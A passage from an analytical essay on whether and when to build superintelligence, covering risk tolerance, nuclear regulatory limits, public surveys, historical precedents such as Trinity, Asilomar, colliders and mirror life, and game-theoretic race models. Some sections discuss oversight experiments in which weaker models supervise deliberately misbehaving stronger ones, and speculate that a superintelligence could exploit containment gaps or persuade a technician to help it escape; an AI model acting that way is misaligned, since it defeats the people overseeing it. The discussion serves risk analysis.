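The people in the three rows agree about every probability, and each wants to maximize their expected years of life. If the risk is now 50%, someone with ten years left should want to launch more than twelve years sooner than someone with sixty years left.

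Illness and poverty have a similar effect, because someone whose life is going badly has less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch, and people who are comfortable and secure should prefer a later one. He notes that people in rich countries also have more years left in which to wait, on average, because their longer life expectancy outweighs the younger populations of poor countries.

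Many theories of public policy give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this would favour launching sooner than his main models recommend, but that depends partly on who counts as worse off. On a view he calls "full cup", dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little benefit. The young would then have most to lose from a failed launch and the old would have little to gain from a successful one, so the best launch date would be significantly later.

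Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects long lives seem less valuable than they are because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain, which a superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

Buchak also uses caution to argue for giving priority to the worse off. She argues that people who didn't know which member of society they would turn out to be should worry most about ending up near the bottom. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects the argument's assumption that these people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Buchak (2026) still defends a close connection between taking risks for others and distributing benefits and burdens. With superintelligence, though, caution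 and priority seem to conflict, because caution on behalf of strangers requires builders to accept only a lower chance of disaster, while priority for the old and ill is a reason to accept a higher one.

### Future generations

Bostrom's models leave out people who don't exist yet, and counting humanity's survival instead can make the optimal delay much longer. In Häggström's example, a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If one also counts the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in the future, an estimate of Bostrom's that Häggström calls conservative, the expected loss rises to ten billion lives.

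Häggström doesn't rely on this. He is wary of multiplying very small probabilities by very large numbers, and he sees no need to argue about people a million years from now when AI might kill everyone now alive by 2030.

Future people can't consent or vote, and nobody knows their attitudes to risk. Buchak concludes that we should be very cautious when our choices mainly affect them. Mogensen objects that these choices also determine who will exist. If humanity dies out, there will be no later people whose attitudes we failed to respect. Mogensen adds that no known way of combining individuals' interests both respects their attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it isn't.

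Caution might not even favour survival, because humanity's future could go terribly wrong. In a simplified model, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew shows that someone who cares about total well-being and is cautious enough should prefer humanity to die out early. Pettigrew finds this conclusion disturbing and takes it as a reason to distrust that style of reasoning. Still, people who appeal to future generations need to say how good they expect those generations' lives to be, and how much weight they give to the chance that they will be terrible.

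### Limits for reactors and aircraft

Governments already decide how much risk companies may impose on people who haven't individually agreed to it. In Britain, Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the national safety regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The regulator did so in HSE (1988), and its approach still shapes the limits for nuclear sites.

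The current nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), is consulting on a new edition of its standards. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) treats a yearly risk of death to any one member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Other writers sometimes misquote these figures as risks per plant. For accidents at a site that would kill 100 people or more, the corresponding figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

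ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) calls a risk between the two limits "tolerable" rather than acceptable. People put up with such a risk for its benefits, on the understanding that someone is controlling it properly. The operator must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Most of the limits are guidance for inspectors and have no legal force of their own.

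In American aviation, the federal regulator, not the companies, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents. Failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies mostly choose their own limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that they usually define those limits by what a model can do rather than by the chance of harm.

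People at these companies have nevertheless estimated the chance of disaster. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. In 2025, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%.

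A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year. That is roughly a hundred times ONR's upper limit for one member of the public, and a thousand times its upper limit for accidents that kill 100 people.

The figures differ in how they were produced and what they cover. Nuclear engineers calculate theirs by analysing in detail what could fail. Hubinger's is a personal judgement, and Axios notes that inside an AI laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Amodei's 25% could also include bad outcomes short of extinction. ONR's limits cover accidents at a single site, while the estimates for AI cover a whole industry.

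The benefits differ too. A country can get electricity without a particular reactor, but Bostrom thinks a successful superintelligence could remove most of the risk of death that people already face. ONR allows an operator to raise the risk temporarily to reach a much lower one, for instance by breaking into an old reactor's containment to dismantle it. The case for building superintelligence sounds similar, but ONR also expects the operator to stay in control of the hazard throughout, and Hubinger said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

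Other differences make the comparison look worse for AI. ONR's limit for an accident that kills 100 people is already ten times stricter than its limit for one person's death, and extinction would kill eight billion. When a hazard is large and the risk uncertain, ONR's inspectors may focus on how much harm the hazard could do, and they expect a more rigorous demonstration of safety. So British nuclear regulators do treat some kinds of ignorance as a reason to demand more of the builder.

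ONR doesn't apply its numerical limits to sabotage, because it thinks numerical estimates don't suit an "intelligent adversary" who plans deliberately. A superintelligence pursuing its own aims would be more like a saboteur than a faulty valve. By that standard, a builder couldn't get permission just by presenting a low enough risk estimate.

### What surveys have asked the public

If Scharding is right that the average person's attitude should decide, builders need to know what risks the public would accept. The best-known polling question doesn't measure that. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, and 70% agreed. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement.

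Agreeing that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" doesn't commit anyone to refusing to build a smarter system. That wording comes from a public statement of May 2023, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed while their companies went on building more powerful systems. Someone could make preventing extinction a priority and still accept Aaronson's 2% risk.

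Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked a similar question, and one about probability, at an event of about an hour at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him and took questions from the audience.

Before and after it, the audience estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. They were told to assume that AI companies would go ahead largely unimpeded, and they chose from seven ranges. Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

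These people do not represent the public. They chose to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and only about half of the roughly 180 people in the room completed both surveys. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the study's researchers. Even before the talk, their average estimate was about 50%, compared with 16% among 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. That question didn't assume that companies would go ahead unimpeded.

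Of the 15 audience members who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The groups are small, but the pattern suggests that an hour of argument can change newcomers' estimates a lot. If so, a vote on superintelligence could depend heavily on whom the voters had just heard, which is a practical problem for Häggström's well-informed electorate.

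These surveys all measured either how likely people think a disaster is or how urgently they want someone to prevent it. To measure risk tolerance, a survey would have to ask everyone to assume the same chance of disaster, say 8%, and the same benefits, and then ask whether they would build the system.

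## What did earlier builders do when they could not rule out disaster?

Before the first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945, physicists on the project worried that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They settled the question among themselves, in secret, and no government polled the public. Biologists and particle physicists later handled similar fears differently. Since 2024, biologists have been trying to persuade each other never to make a kind of organism that some of them had hoped to create.

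### Setting fire to the atmosphere

At a small meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the heat of the explosion started enough of these reactions, each layer of burning air might ignite the next. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they decided to continue the work while trying to quantify the risk, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first.

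The physicist Hans Bethe soon found that nitrogen was extremely unlikely to burn in this way. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller then wrote up a fuller calculation, which Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Fire can spread through air only if the hot air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Most of the loss comes from hot electrons, which give off X-rays that escape through the transparent air. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version, they assumed that nuclei would fuse whenever they touched and that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, about the most it could. Even then, the air lost energy faster than it gained it. The margin was narrowest above 100 billion degrees, far hotter than the bombs of the time could make the air, and the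 losses there were still about 1.6 times the gains.

The three dated their report August 1946, a year after the test, and ended it less confidently than they began. They wrote that some less simple kind of burning remained a distant possibility, and that further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and no satisfactory experiments supported it. In October 1945, Teller had told Enrico Fermi that the risk was greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts at the time of that test.

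In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe says it was absolutely clear before the test that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. That day he worried instead that a part he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle. James Conant, another leader of the project, saw the flash last longer than he expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

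Later work supported Bethe. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions, and its physicists found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller's group had assumed. In 1979, two physicists at Livermore calculated that igniting the oceans would require a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain. The largest bomb anyone has exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba, yielded 50 megatons.

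### Three chances in a million?

The number people most often quote from this episode may never have been anybody's estimate. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with Compton in a magazine. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her as writing that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

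Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, who hadn't seen the calculations. Bethe thought ignition was impossible, so there had never been a probability to calculate. The figure has also changed as people have repeated it. Horgan gives it as one in three million, while a 2025 paper on AI gives three in 100,000, which is 90 times higher.

If Compton did accept a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere, he accepted up to about 7,000 deaths on average, since the world then had about 2.3 billion people. Otherwise, the physicists probably had no numerical limit. They went ahead because those who had studied the problem were convinced that the air would not burn.

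*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers make a calculation of this kind. It calls the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control the "Compton constant", though it describes the story behind the name as apocryphal. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author, wants the companies building superintelligence to calculate this probability themselves, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*.

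Engels and colleagues took a step towards such a number by having weaker AI models supervise stronger ones that were working against them in games. They estimated how often supervision would succeed against a model 400 Elo points stronger, a gap at which the better chess player scores about 91%. The estimates ranged from 9% to 52%, depending on the game. They caution that the games are much simpler than real supervision, and that they had to instruct the stronger models to misbehave.

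This method has little in common with the 1946 calculation. Konopinski and his colleagues could put a ceiling on the danger because physics told them the most energy that two nitrogen nuclei can release. Nobody knows a comparable ceiling on what a superintelligence could do to escape, so an honest estimate of the Compton constant would for now be a wide range, like Karl's 1% to 30%. Asking companies for one could still be useful, because they would have to state their assumptions, which others could then check.

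### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put off the experiment. Nobody knew whether the bacteria could spread cancer. There were no cases to count, and biologists had no theory that could rule it out the way physicists had ruled out setting the atmosphere on fire.

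In a 1974 letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on only two kinds of experiment. The first was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new genes for toxins. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated the potential risk, and that the moratorium would delay some worthwhile experiments.

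The wait lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched its estimated danger. Riskier experiments needed better sealed laboratories and weakened organisms that could not survive outside them. Roy Curtiss's laboratory produced a strain of *E. coli* that needed a nutrient missing from the human gut and died in bile. The meeting still ruled out a few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens.

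In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for government-funded research. Some people outside the field thought scientists should not decide such matters alone. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of ordinary residents studied the question. In early 1977, the panel recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards.

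Biologists working under containment could find out how dangerous recombinant DNA research was. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice were far less likely to catch the virus this way than from the virus itself. Others found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very hard to turn into anything that could cause an epidemic. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

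James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the moratorium as a mistake because the danger had turned out to be imaginary. But nobody knew that in 1974, and finding out took only a short delay and some inconvenient laboratory rules, which makes the moratorium a clear example of option value.

In *Nature* in 2008, Berg doubted that scientists could easily do the same again. Most of those at Asilomar worked for public institutions and could agree on rules without threatening anybody's business. He thought it would be too late once companies dominated a field, as they now do in AI.

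### Cosmic rays and colliders

Particle colliders smash atomic nuclei or smaller particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened near New York in 2000, some people feared it would produce a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical matter that might convert every nucleus it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Others feared a collision might tip empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything. When CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, prepared to start the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008, people worried mostly about black holes.

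Physicists could test the fear that a collider might cause a disaster without relying on their theories of exotic matter, because cosmic rays already cause similar collisions in nature. These particles from space have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions were dangerous, the Moon should have been destroyed by now.

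The Moon's survival does not rule out danger from a collider, because a cosmic ray that hits the Moon would produce a fast-moving strangelet, which might pass through harmlessly, while two beams that meet head-on could produce a slow one. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any slow strangelets these collisions produced would eventually end up in new stars and destroy them. The physicists used the number of stars that explode to calculate that the chance of a dangerous strangelet was below 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

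The physicist Adrian Kent argued in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004) that such a limit should be judged by the number of deaths it allows, not by how reassuring it sounds. Over ten years, the limit comes to 2 in 100 million, which allows up to 120 deaths on average with six billion people alive. Another group's most cautious limit allowed 60,000. Kent calculated that to be consistent with existing policy on radiation, the yearly chance of catastrophe should be no higher than about 1 in 10¹⁵, even if future generations were given no weight.

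The physicists didn't believe the risk was as high as these limits, because they had strong, separate theoretical reasons to think no dangerous strangelet would form. Kent criticized several of them for presenting the cosmic-ray limits as reassuring enough on their own, without asking how many expected deaths an experiment could justify.

The laboratories assessed the risk themselves, through committees of physicists. When opponents of the LHC sued in Hawaii, the court dismissed the case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the physics. CERN never set a numerical limit on the risk. Its physicists concluded that black holes posed no significant risk, and *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰.

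### When the calculation may be wrong

A probability of 1 in 10⁴⁰ is far smaller than the chance that somebody made a mistake in working it out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters. A safety report gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. The full chance is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

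Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave one chance in a thousand of disaster. Then

P(disaster) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

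The chance that the scientists made a mistake is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all checked as closely as the best ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The argument about strangelets has around 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. The possibility of a mistake would then add more risk than the calculated 2 in a billion, unless the chance of disaster given a mistake were below about 1 in 1.5 million.

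Experts have made mistakes of this kind when the stakes were high. In 1954, bomb designers at Los Alamos expected a test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had left out a form of lithium that turned out to supply most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. RHIC's safety case also had a gap. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after RHIC had been running for five years.

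Tegmark and Bostrom also found an argument that avoids the gap. If catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early enough for observers to evolve before a catastrophe struck. The Earth formed rather late, so such catastrophes must be rare. On this basis, they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year, although their argument could contain a mistake too.

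Ord and colleagues then applied their formula to the LHC. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from running it, the total risk had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster in that case had to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be bold to assume a figure that low without an argument for it.

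This last number is also the weakest part of their case, because nobody knows how to estimate it. A mistake in the proof that a bridge is safe doesn't mean that the bridge will probably fall. Someone who put the chance of disaster at one in a billion even if the LHC safety argument was flawed would have no reason to worry. Ord and colleagues show that the real risk may differ from a tiny calculated one, but they don't show that it is large.

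Finding a second argument that doesn't rely on the first is better than arguing about that number. If two independent arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano did something like this for the LHC. They argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, and that any that didn't would keep their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. They also argued that if both claims were wrong, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

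A one in a thousand chance of a flaw in the reasoning hardly matters to someone who already puts the risk from superintelligence at 10%, because it could raise the estimate to at most 10.1%. But it would matter a great deal if a company claimed that its superintelligence had only a one in a million chance of causing a disaster. If outsiders thought there was a 5% chance that the company's argument was flawed, and a 20% chance of disaster if it was, they should put the risk at about 1%.

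### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed sugars and its proteins from left-handed amino acids. Mirror life would be an organism, such as a bacterium, with all of these molecules reversed.

Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other microbes that prey on bacteria might not recognise it either, and antibiotics might not work. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) describes the fear that the bacterium could multiply unchecked through people, crops and wildlife.

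Some of the scientists who raised the alarm about mirror cells might have built one themselves. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million in grants for work aimed at designing and building synthetic mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell before she helped write the warning. In December 2024, she and her colleagues, 38 scientists in all according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report.

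The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria couldn't test one without making it, so they reasoned from what is known about immunity, ecology and mirror molecules. They wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, though they did not claim that disaster was likely. They argued that nobody should create such organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. This standard puts the burden of proof on the builder, as Hunt and Yampolskiy want to do with superintelligence.

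Not everyone is alarmed about mirror life. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), the materials scientist Richard Robinson points out that nobody knows whether a mirror organism would be viable or competitive outside a carefully controlled laboratory. Another expert in the same piece does not take the threat seriously at all, because no one has come close to making such an organism. Ireland reports estimates that overcoming the technical problems will take 10 to 30 years.

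Official bodies have mostly agreed with the people who raised the alarm, but they have issued advice rather than laws. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board concluded that mirror life could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity. According to UNU, the United Nations' university, the board's brief rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high, and calls for responsible policy well before anyone can create such life. The World Health Organization published guidance in February 2026. In the United States, the National Academies held a workshop on the technical questions. The Carnegie Endowment describes an international working group that is drafting policies to prevent mirror life.

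Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) go furthest in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, urging the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are. They reject the usual approach of watching for warning signs and tightening the rules in response, because there may be few signs and the first successful experiment may produce something nobody can contain. In *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, Nield (2026) reported in November a possible way to detect mirror life, which might help people notice an escape, but they would still need a way to stop it.

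### How superintelligence compares

The table compares the four cases with superintelligence. "Outside evidence" means evidence that did not depend on the builders' theory of what would happen.

| Case | Could people contain a failure? | Outside evidence before going ahead | Cost of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | No | Almost none | Perhaps a German bomb, until Germany surrendered in May 1945 |
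| Recombinant DNA | Probably, in sealed laboratories with weakened bacteria | Little at first, then tests under containment | Slower research and later medicines |
| Colliders | No | Billions of years of cosmic rays | Some knowledge of physics |
| Mirror life | Probably not | Only studies of mirror molecules and ordinary bacteria | Small, because mirror molecules are useful without mirror cells |
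| Superintelligence | Unclear | Only weaker AI systems | Possibly enormous |

Superintelligence looks most like mirror life in how hard it could be to contain. Both might spread beyond anyone's control soon after somebody first makes them. A computer is easier to switch off than a microbe is to remove from the soil, but a superintelligence, unlike a bacterium, might look for gaps in its containment. Curtiss could weaken his bacteria by making them depend on a nutrient, whereas a superintelligence might persuade a technician to supply whatever it needed. Asilomar's method of starting with the safest experiments and relaxing the rules as results come in works well for today's AI models. It would work for a superintelligence only if builders could contain it securely while they studied it.

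Cosmic rays produce more violent collisions than the LHC does, but AI developers have no comparable evidence from nature, and every system they have studied is weaker than the one they are worried about. Their position is closer to that of the physicists of 1945, who also had to extrapolate. But those physicists had a nuclear theory that let them exaggerate every danger and still find a margin of safety, and AI developers have no such theory.

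Mirror life and superintelligence differ most in what people would give up by not building them. Mirror versions of proteins may make longer-lasting drugs, and chemists can produce them without building a living cell, so biologists can give up mirror life and keep most of its benefits. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a panel at which Gérard Escher argued for narrow red lines of this kind. Drawing one for AI would require finding a point below superintelligence at which most of the benefits were already available. Weaker systems can probably provide many of them, but may well not provide Bostrom's 1,400-year lives.

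Nobody who approved the Trinity test or the colliders appears to have thought that the chance of destroying the world was anywhere near 10%, as some people at AI companies think it is with superintelligence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the probabilities people claim for AI are very far from tiny. It concludes that AI is little affected by an objection critics sometimes make to precaution, that acting on a tiny chance of an immense disaster would forbid almost everything. Anyone who cites Trinity as a precedent for building superintelligence therefore needs an argument as reassuring as Bethe's, and no such argument exists yet.

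### Learning from disasters that did not happen

None of the feared catastrophes occurred, but this does little to show that such fears are usually exaggerated. Suppose a thousand planets like ours each run a nuclear test with a 10% chance of burning the atmosphere. About 900 survive, and historians on all of them conclude that the test was harmless and the worriers were wrong, just as they would if the risk had been zero. The fact that the air did not burn in 1945 is therefore weak evidence about whether the decision to test was a good one, and the later measurements at Oak Ridge are much stronger evidence.

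This bias is weaker for recombinant DNA. An escaped bacterium would probably have made some people ill without killing everyone, and doctors would have noticed. Decades of experiments without such an outbreak are therefore evidence that the original fears were too strong.

Failures that do not kill everyone can also show how reliable expert judgement is. Castle Bravo is one example. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses another, the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after NASA dismissed warnings from its contractors' engineers about launching. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to support them either. Such cases suggest that capable people with strong reasons to be careful make mistakes much more often than one time in a million.

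Refusing to build something also means losing evidence about its risks. If nobody makes mirror life, we will never find out whether it would have been dangerous, and people who think the warnings were overblown can go on thinking so.

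## Does the case for refusing bind every builder, including rivals and AI systems?

Suppose a company puts the chance that its superintelligence would cause a disaster at 15%. In the worked example, building is then worth 85 and not building is worth 90, so the company should refuse. But the value of 90 is based on the assumption that nobody else builds a superintelligence either. If a rival is going to launch one anyway, the company can't preserve the present course by refusing to build.

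Vinge made this reply in 1993, and people who run AI companies still make it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Elon Musk has given it as a reason for joining the race.

### When "someone else will build it" is a good reason

Write q for the chance that a rival builds if the company refuses. Suppose the rival is less careful, so that its system carries a 20% risk and is worth 80. Refusing is then worth

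(1 − q) × 90 + q × 80 = 90 − 10q.

This drops below 85 when q is above one half. A company that is fairly sure its rival will build should therefore build a system it would refuse to build if it had no rival.

If the rival is just as careful as the company, the result changes. Refusing is then worth 90 − 5q, which never drops below 85, even if the rival is certain to build. So the fact that somebody else will build it justifies joining only if the company is safer than whoever would take its place, and companies that each believe this about themselves can't all be right. The company also has to stay safer while it races. If competition pushes its own risk up to 20%, it loses the advantage that justified joining.

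Refusing may also give safety research more time. MIRI estimates in its draft that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That is a modest gain. If research were cutting a 20% risk by a tenth each year, six more months would lower the risk by about one percentage point, and only if the rival used the research.

### A race between two states

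The calculation above treats the rival's plans as fixed, but the rival may base them on what it sees the company do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this with two states that each choose to race or pause.

Winning the race safely is worth 1 to a state. Losing it safely is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and more if the loser shares in the benefits. If there is a disaster, both states lose C. If a racing state wins, the chance of disaster is 15%. A pausing state works slowly enough to remove the risk, and it can still win, though it is less likely to.

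Take two equally capable states in a race where the winner takes everything. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely. With the paper's main settings, a state that breaks the pause and races has about an 82% chance of winning. Allowing for the 15% risk, its chance of a safe win is about 69.5%. It has gained 19.5 percentage points and created a 12.3% chance of disaster, so racing pays only if

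0.195 > 0.123 × C,

which means that C must be below about 1.6.

Pausing achieves much less if the other state is already racing. It lowers the chance of disaster only from 15% to 12.3%, because the other state will probably win the race, and its system could also cause the disaster. Pausing also cuts the pausing state's own chance of a safe win from 42.5% to about 18%, so it is worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9.

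When C is below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. When C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these values, each does best by copying the other, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other.

A state with a C of 8.9 would still accept up to about a 10% chance of disaster to win the race rather than lose it safely. A state with a C of 1.6 would accept up to 39%. A government that would accept only 2% has a C of 49, and in this model it should stop even if its rival doesn't.

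The paper's formulas give the following thresholds for C in other kinds of race.

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, safe loser gets 30% of the winner's payoff | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, winner takes everything, more luck involved | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with a 90% chance of winning if both choose alike | at any C | 1.0 |
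| Laggard with a 10% chance | 3.7 | 16.8 |

A state with a long lead can stop more easily, because it will probably win anyway. If C is between 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Above 3.7, both pause. If the two rivals are equal, C must reach 8.9 before a joint pause is the only stable outcome.

Roussel and colleagues describe the third row as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so the setting measures how much luck decides the race. A state gains less by cutting corners when luck matters more. This uncertainty favours stopping, but it is about who will win, not what the system will do afterwards.

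The model favors pausing in one respect, because it assumes that a pause makes superintelligence completely safe. It models only a delay, so it can't show whether states would agree never to build. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% to cover catastrophes milder than extinction, for which they report median forecasts of around 5%. A government that treated the 15% as the probability of extinction would exaggerate the danger. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding more states to the model would narrow the conditions under which states would pause.

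The paper concludes that competition still dominates, but that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people assume, because governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. Its evidence is open letters, polls, summits and new government safety institutes. This is fairly weak, because a government can set up a safety institute and fund a race in the same year. Two of the paper's authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

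Critics of a moratorium doubt that rivals would join. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, and argued that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That is a good objection to an American moratorium when C is low or China is close behind, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that China joins and other countries can check.

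### Whom does each reason bind?

People who want to stop give different reasons, and some of those reasons give a rival more cause to stop than others do.

The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would be "a power that we could neither understand nor control", according to the Future of Life Institute, and Hunt and Yampolskiy argue similarly. This argument from ignorance applies to every builder who is equally ignorant, but a rival can reply that it understands its own system better. It can also reply, correctly, that ignorance alone doesn't favour refusing.

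A forecast of disaster gives more builders a reason to refuse than uncertainty alone does. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, nobody gains by building it first, not even a risk-seeking government. Anyone who accepts their forecast has a selfish reason to stop, but most rivals don't accept it.

Someone can also think that disaster is unlikely but that the risk is still too high. A rival with more tolerance for risk could agree about the probability and keep building. Other countries can still object that the rival is exposing them to a risk they never accepted. That objection gives them grounds for a treaty or for pressure, even if they can't persuade the rival that it is making a mistake.

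MIRI, the institute behind the forecast that everyone would die, also appeals to unacceptable risk. Its draft treaty addresses governments that put the chance of extinction at "only" 10%. MIRI argues that even this chance is unacceptable, since governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

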